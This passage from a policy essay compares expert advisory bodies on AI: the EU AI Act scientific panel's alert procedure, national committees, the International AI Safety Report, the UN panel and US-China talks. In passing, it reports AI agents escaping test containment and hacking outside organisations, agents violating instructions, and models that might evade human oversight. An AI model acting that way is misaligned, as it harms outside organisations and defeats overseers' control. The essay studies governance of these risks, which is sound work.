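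The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, and the members include Yoshua Bengio. The ban on working for an AI provider applies only during a member's two-year term, so the Commission was able to appoint Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. They give the panel some inside knowledge without a current financial tie. But many of its best-known members have spent years warning about advanced AI, and a company that receives a critical report will probably say that the panel leans towards caution.

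The panel's main power is the qualified alert, which works as follows:

1. Members can begin preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for officials to ask. Under European Commission's *Article 90*, they need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the Act's most strictly regulated class. The law presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).
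2. They gather evidence. Three members can ask for a public hearing. If they need a company's documents, the member leading the task can ask the Commission to demand them, provided that a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has two weeks to accept or refuse.
3. A majority of the whole panel must vote for the alert, which means 31 members if every seat is filled. The alert has to set out the facts and the reasons and name a contact at the company.
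4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to choose between opening a case and closing the alert. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until it has it. Before acting, it must inform a board of representatives from the member states.
5. If it opens a case, the Commission can demand information from the company. The AI Office can also test the model itself, with access through the company's interface or to its source code, as European Commission's *Article 92* explains. It can appoint members of the panel to do the testing.
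6. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under European Commission's *Article 93*. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three panel members advise on the measures.

The steps from an alert to a recall give outside experts a more direct route to a binding decision than any other system described here, but the route depends on officials at almost every stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage from the Act's introduction in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The operative article allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to, and an article prevails over the introduction where they differ.

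The detailed rules also leave some odd gaps. The AI Office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses to request a company's documents, but not if it closes an alert, which is the panel's most serious warning.

Members receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so anyone who prepares an alert unprompted does it unpaid, alongside another job. Only a member whom officials have appointed to lead a task can ask for a company's documents. Members who suspect a danger that the AI Office has overlooked may therefore have to make their case from public evidence, although an independent alert would be most useful in that situation.

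### No known alert so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had sent a qualified alert. It could have sent one confidentially, since alerts go through a secure channel and the rules on publishing the panel's opinions exempt trade secrets. But the Commission has described the panel's work in some detail without mentioning one.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full investigative powers. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten months of that year.

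The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked developers about the safety and security of their models. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

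The panel then held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping control and AI systems that improve AI. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Panel members supplied some of the questions for the companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU and explain what they had changed since.

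These questions are the panel's clearest effect so far. They also help explain why the panel has sent no alert about the escaped agents, since the AI Office was already investigating and an alert would have added little. The panel's influence will be better tested when it has concerns about a model that officials do not share.

It is unclear how far the Act reaches in such cases. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research and testing, which is when the recent incidents happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* If the lawmakers are right, the Commission might have no power to act on a well-founded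 alert from the panel about an unreleased model.

The AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei told AFP that it needs more staff, as well as political backing. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the American testing group METR, to help it recognise models that might evade human oversight.

American pressure may affect what the Commission does with an alert. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission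 could satisfy her with a firm request for documents. Ordering the recall of an American model would be a far bigger step and could lead to tariffs, which an expert panel cannot prevent.

### France's committee and the fight over general-purpose models

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed legal duties for developers of general-purpose models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. If they had succeeded, the panel might have had few binding rules to help enforce.

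Two months earlier, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had appointed a committee on generative AI, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its 15 or so members included Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, and Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Yann LeCun of Meta, a well-known sceptic about extinction risk, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind were also members.

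Mistral, then a few months old, had a clear interest in the dispute. It argued that duties designed for large American companies would burden a small challenger more. The argument has some merit, because testing and documentation have fixed costs. But a small company can also release a dangerous model, and Mistral published the weights of its models, which nobody can take back once they are downloaded.

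The committee's report appeared in March 2024, too late to explain France's position. By then the EU had agreed on a compromise that kept binding duties for the most capable models and relaxed some of them for open ones, and France had reluctantly accepted it. Mensch and O could have influenced the government privately, but President Macron had been warning about over-regulation before the committee existed, and Germany and Italy took the same side without the committee's advice. The committee's membership is better evidence of the government's existing views than of the reasons for them.

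The report mostly recommended ways to accelerate AI development. It proposed spending about €5 billion a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power and easier access to personal data for research. Macron later announced large investments, including, at the February 2025 Paris summit, €109 billion for data centres and other projects. Most of that money was to come from private and foreign investors, who had their own reasons to build in France, such as its plentiful nuclear power, so the committee deserves little credit for it.

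The committee also wanted France to build its own capacity to evaluate and govern AI. In January 2025 the government created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, known as INESIA, by linking existing public bodies. The committee's recommendation came first, so it may have influenced the decision. But the government may also have acted because Britain, the United States and Japan already had such institutes, and France was about to host an international AI summit, where lacking one would have been embarrassing.

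### Japan, India and Canada

Japan's main advisory body was the AI Strategy Council, which the government set up in May 2023 under the computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo. In early 2025 a study group under the council recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action wherever possible, with a short new law to coordinate policy and let the government gather information. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed that May, lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance but sets no fines. Matsuo then led a new expert panel that advised on the first national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Members of the ruling party had drafted a stricter bill in 2024, with duties for the developers of the most powerful models, so the experts may have helped make the law lighter. Business groups and officials who worried about Japan's slow adoption of AI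 also pressed for a lighter law.

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models, then dropped the demand within two weeks after start-ups protested. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, later drafted national guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025. The committee advised against a separate AI law for the time being. It proposed a governance group of senior officials, a supporting committee of experts and a bigger role for India's new safety institute, which works through universities. The government adopted this approach, but ministers had already abandoned compulsory permission under pressure, so the committee gave reasons for a course they had chosen before it advised them.

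Canada has some of the world's most respected AI scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but it has struggled to turn their warnings into law. Bengio urged Parliament to pass an AI bill quickly, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, appointed a task force of more than two dozen people from companies, universities and other organisations and gave it 30 days to propose ideas for a new national strategy. The members worked separately on topics such as research, adoption, infrastructure and safety and did not have to agree on a report, which let the minister choose among their proposals. He had already said in June that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, so any strategy that favours growth would fail the influence test.

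### Growth, rivalry and fear without the leading developers

A country that does not host the leading developers gains less from delaying a model. In the earlier example, a delay removed 30 percent of the danger, a benefit of 3 units. Suppose Canadians faced the same danger as Americans, and Canada alone kept a new model off its market. Attackers elsewhere could still use the model against Canadian hospitals, so the delay might remove only 3 percent of the danger, a benefit of 0.3 units. If Canadian businesses lost 1 unit by waiting, the delay would not be worth it.

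Advisers in such a country can recommend more useful measures than a delay. AISI's tests helped British companies prepare for attacks, and such testing works wherever the model comes from. A government can also ask for early access to models, fix its own networks and press for an international agreement.

The EU is an exception because its market is large. If making one safe version of a model is cheaper than maintaining a separate European one, an EU rule can reduce the danger everywhere. But developers may release a model late in Europe or not at all, and the rule would then mostly hurt European businesses.

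Hardly anyone expects Japan or Canada to win a race to the most powerful AI, so leaders worry more about depending on foreign technology than about losing the lead. After the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the EU had to wait months to test Mythos, AFP reported, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. Britain had tested an early version before release, even though it had no AI law and the EU did. Legal powers over a company are of limited use when another government can stop the company from complying.

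This fear of dependence tends to produce advice that accelerates AI development. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* describes an expert forum the Commission has created for European developers, investors and industrial companies. The Commission has also appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI. Speeding up AI in Europe is less dangerous than it would be in California if it mainly spreads existing systems to more businesses, but it could add to the danger if it creates another frontier developer.

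EU leaders heard both sides at their first summit discussion on AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Foo reported in *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* that Mensch and Hinton would brief them. The leaders agreed to return to the subject in February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Von der Leyen spoke afterwards about mobilising €30 billion for seven large computing centres and estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment to depend less on foreign technology. Most of the immediate plans were closer to Mensch's interests than to Hinton's warnings, though the Commission had been working on them long before either man spoke.

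Five days later, the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) recorded presentations to the member states by both Snabe and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Separating advice on growth from advice on danger has an advantage over the British arrangement of 2024, because someone is responsible for arguing for each. Officials still have to weigh one against the other, and the Commission has an interest in both because it promotes European AI and also enforces the Act.

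France's experience suggests that a government's support for strict AI rules can weaken quickly once the country has a developer of its own. A government with no AI company to protect loses little by supporting strict rules for foreign companies. By late 2023 France had a promising AI company, and it resisted rules that it might otherwise have welcomed. But two other large EU member states also resisted them, and only one of these, Germany, had a comparable start-up, so protecting a national champion cannot be the whole explanation.

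The table compares all eight systems, including those of the United States and China. "Clearest effect" means the change that is easiest to trace to advisers, even if other pressures contributed to it.

| System | Who appoints the advisers | Access to models | Publication | Duty to reply | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers and the prime minister | Voluntary, often before release | AISI publishes many results; the action plan was public | None, though ministers answered all 50 recommendations | Developers fixed weaknesses that AISI found |
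| European Union | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission can demand it and share what it learns with some panel members | Opinions, except for confidential material | The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks, but need not explain closing it | The 2018 group's requirements became duties in the AI Act |
| France | The prime minister | None for the committee, though some members ran or worked for developers | Public report | None | Possibly the creation of INESIA |
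| Japan | The government | Voluntary, through a testing institute | Public reports | None | A light law without fines |
| India | The technology ministry and the government's chief scientific adviser | No guaranteed access | Public guidelines | None | National guidelines without a new law |
| Canada | The AI minister | None for the task force; voluntary for a separate testing institute | Public proposals | None | None yet clear |
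| United States | The president, department heads or Congress | Voluntary, through CAISSI | Uneven; officials stopped CAISSI's reports on leading American models | The president must respond within a year to some public reports | A Pentagon AI centre began reporting to the department's top leaders |
| China | Party leaders and ministries | State-linked bodies test products, on terms that are often unclear | Standards and some reports; advice to leaders stays secret | None | Experts shaped the wording of rules on loss of control |

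## International panels and talks between rival powers

When a national adviser recommends delaying a frontier model, the usual objection is that a rival country will not wait. This objection is much weaker if the rival waits too. In the earlier example, a delay prevented 3 units of harm but could cause 4, mostly by helping the rival take the lead. If both countries delayed, the only harm would be the 1 unit of lost growth. But to agree to this, each leader would have to believe that the danger is real and that the other side couldn't cheat unnoticed. Scientists from several countries have tried to help with both problems.

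### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting project, the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AISI helps run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed.

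The writers send early drafts to specialists, then a fuller draft to experts nominated by governments, a group of senior scientists, companies and campaign groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, so no government can veto a sentence.

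The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific policies, which helps it attract people who would never agree on what to do. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who thought AI Impacts' survey was biased towards that fear. A government can also nominate an expert without committing itself to anything.

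The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so a minister can praise it and do nothing, and its influence is almost impossible to trace. Leaving out recommendations doesn't make the report entirely apolitical, because the choice of which dangers to describe affects which ones governments worry about. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, with good reason, since a new UN panel covers the wider subject.

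A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 20-hour simulated attack in fewer than half of its attempts. The figures are not directly comparable, because the February one is for tasks that agents complete reliably, but a minister relying on the February report would have been badly prepared for the April result.

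### The missing American nominee

In July 2025, the British government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, covered 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia and the Philippines had not yet chosen anyone. China had nominated the AI researcher Zeng Yi, and the United States had nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

The 2026 edition lists all those countries and organisations except the United States. The list begins with "including", so there could be an American it doesn't mention, but the editors are unlikely to have left out the country that leads the field by accident.

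The writers still include researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT, and the leading American developers reviewed the draft. But the project seems to have lost an official inside the American government who would promote its findings there, which was among the nominees' duties in 2025. This matters because the American government could do more than any other to act on a finding that called for restraint.

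### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote in August 2025. It limited the panel to civilian uses of AI and allowed no more than two members of any one nationality. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

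In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's choices for the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two of its members are nevertheless American scientists.

The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July covering seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its members found growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They expected agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. They also counted more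 than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, and WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reported that hardly anyone had tested whether these work. The first full report is due in 2027, according to *فريق الأمم المتحدة العلمي المستقل يطلق أول تقييم عالمي لفرص الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), from Egypt's Shorouk News.

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel, so the same warning from all three bodies does not count as three independent findings. The two international reports also describe the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms.

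Governments discussed the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member had an equal seat, and the meeting had no power to make binding rules. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group whose top priority was "capacity-building", which mostly means helping poorer countries build and use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

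The governments' priorities make sense given where the technology is concentrated. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Most other governments in Geneva have more reason to fear missing out on AI than building a dangerous model themselves. The panel therefore gets its strongest support from countries that can't slow frontier development, while the United States, which could do the most to slow it, opposes the panel.

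Secretary-General António Guterres has described the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that this is impossible because someone has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. He also thinks the UN takes the spread of AI for granted, and that a rapid spread would make poor countries more dependent on the companies whose power the panel warns about. If he is right, the UN's work as a whole may do more to accelerate the use of AI than to constrain it.

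### How far the climate comparison holds

Supporters of these panels often compare them to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its scientists also avoid prescribing policy, but governments have far more control over the text. Their delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, by consensus.

Line-by-line approval makes a report harder for governments to disown, but it also gives each of them a chance to remove whatever embarrasses it. In 2014 delegates cut figures from a summary that compared the emissions of richer and poorer countries, although the figures stayed in the longer report. An AI panel that worked this way would need American and Chinese officials to agree on every sentence about, for example, how dangerous open-weight models are.

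When a government approves an international panel's findings, it does not commit its successors to them. American delegates had approved IPCC summaries for more than three decades when President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the organisation in January 2026.

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, during which AI went from recognising photographs to attacking computer networks. The International AI Safety Report appears yearly, with shorter updates in between. Its writers can work that fast partly because they don't need approval from governments.

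Climate scientists also had time to become sure of their main finding. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. They studied the same atmosphere over those years, and anyone with the right instrument can measure the carbon dioxide in it. AI researchers study products that companies replace every few months, and much of the evidence belongs to those companies. AI researchers also still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

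The IPCC's record also shows the limits of agreement. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, two years after the panel's first report, so the experts probably helped bring about negotiations. But global emissions kept rising for decades, because each country bore the cost of its own cuts and shared the benefit with everyone else. A country that holds back a frontier model faces a similar problem, with the added fear that a rival will use the delay to overtake it.

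### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the AI talks, which had been frozen for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

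The new talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*, in The Business Times, reported that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. Greer said that American export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI talks, although China had strongly objected to the controls in 2024.

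Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry announced both as well. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry said only that it respected the American wording when it came to the new name.

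Neither side has explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each government would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. An early call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the company would first have to tell the American government, which is still building a system for such reports.

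The US-China safety channel would make an accident less dangerous without slowing AI development, which is what Trump wanted. He told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to "open it up" to China because America was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISSI's comparison of cyber capabilities had suggested a lead of only about four months. Leaders will find it hard to agree on a fair pause if they can't agree on who is ahead or by how much.

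### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Officials described several results afterwards, most of them based on spoken remarks.

| Reported commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements in September | An agenda and named experts |
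| A channel for incidents | Both governments' written statements in September | Which incidents count and what to report |
| AI "always" under human control | Xi's words, in the Chinese account of Shenzhen | A definition, and any reply from Trump |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | A speech by Bessent on 10 November, as something he expected | Confirmation that it has begun |
| Humans involved in military decisions | A television interview with Bessent on 20 November | A written text |
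| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference on 20 November | Any details or date |

The military commitment would be the most important if it held. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he spoke only of "major" operations later in the same interview. The first version might require a person to approve every target when software picks out hundreds a day, while the second might require approval only at the start of the campaign.

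As VOA noted, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI in general but not its military use. The leaders did put other security promises in writing that day, including a declaration with President Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted.

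Bessent may have described a real understanding, since a private promise can still influence both armies. But a future president or general could interpret it however they liked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

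Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" sounded like a change of policy because he had refused new limits two months earlier. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." That week, his Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

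### Talks without technical experts

Neither government has publicly named a technical expert in the 2026 talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names only He, Bessent and Greer. News reports name one other senior participant, Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator. Specialists may have attended or helped prepare for the talks, but outsiders cannot tell who they were or what they advised.

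China at first sought technical talks rather than political ones, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Even in 2024, diplomats from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical AI negotiations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Talks between the United States and China are difficult partly because each side struggles to find the right person to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can both test models and negotiate on national security. The American institute, CAISI, can test models but has little influence, while China's safety association can meet foreign institutes but does no testing.

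An essay in China-US Focus argues for adding scientists from universities and companies to the talks, partly because they could keep the discussion on tests and safety benchmarks and away from politics. They would be useful if the two sides exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, because Treasury officials can't judge whether a Chinese test for self-copying measures the same thing as an American one. Including scientists would also carry a risk, because explaining how to test for a dangerous capability can reveal how to build it.

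### Unofficial meetings

Scientists and former officials from the United States and China also meet privately in Track II talks, while Track 1.5 talks include some serving officials. As the official delegations prepared for and held their May 2024 meeting in Geneva, another group held longer discussions on AI in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reported that about 40 people attended a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 whose topics included AI.

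The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together some of the field's most senior scientists. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its makers.

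Two of these dangers, self-copying and power-seeking, reappeared six months later in the safety framework of TC260, the Chinese standards committee, but both were already familiar from foreign research. The dialogues may have helped make the subject respectable in China, but this evidence doesn't support a stronger claim about their influence.

Russell, Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, so the same small network works through several institutions. The network resembles one of Haas's epistemic communities, but it is better connected in China than in the United States. Yao and his colleagues have some access to officials in Beijing. In Washington, Trump mostly listens to executives, investors and cabinet members from outside the network.

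Some Track II groups aim at smaller practical steps. In October 2025 former officials and experts met in Beijing and discussed how to increase contact between the U.S. and Chinese governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Seven months later the two presidents agreed to restart official AI talks. Bessent also chose to give his November speech on testing to the same committee in New York, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These events don't show that the recommendations had influence, because the trade truce and the rapid progress of models on both sides explain the new talks at least as well.

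The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is a stronger case. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that Washington seek such a promise from China and Russia, and American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in private since 2019. China had not made the promise before, but neither side gave up much by making it, since neither was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. Experts seem to have found something both governments could easily accept.

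### What Pugwash achieved

The usual precedent for these meetings is Pugwash, a series of nuclear weapons conferences named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Some participants had direct access to leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

Historians can trace at least one Pugwash idea into a government's negotiating position. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and underground nuclear tests, so that countries would have to admit fewer foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few of these "black boxes" on Soviet soil. But Kennedy wanted more inspections than Khrushchev would allow, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests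 legal.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet records and interviews, that such contacts also helped change Soviet leaders' minds about missile defence. American scientists told their Soviet colleagues from the mid-1960s that defences would provoke the other side to build more missiles. Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for such defences in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty to limit them. Cost, technical problems and fear of a better American system also pushed Soviet leaders towards limits, so Evangelista's case is persuasive but not conclusive.

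Scientists outside Pugwash went further in 1986. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American officials had long complained that the Soviet Union would never permit such monitoring. Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the scientists showed that the two sides could check each other's conduct.

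AI scientists do not yet have an equivalent of the seismometers that detect nuclear tests from a distance. In Venice in September 2024, participants in the International Dialogues called for research on verification, but counting chips or inspecting data centres would require far more access than seismic monitoring does. An easier first step would be for American and Chinese testers to run the same tests on the same open-weight model and compare results. American and British testers did something similar with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and neither government would have to reveal a secret model to repeat the exercise with China.
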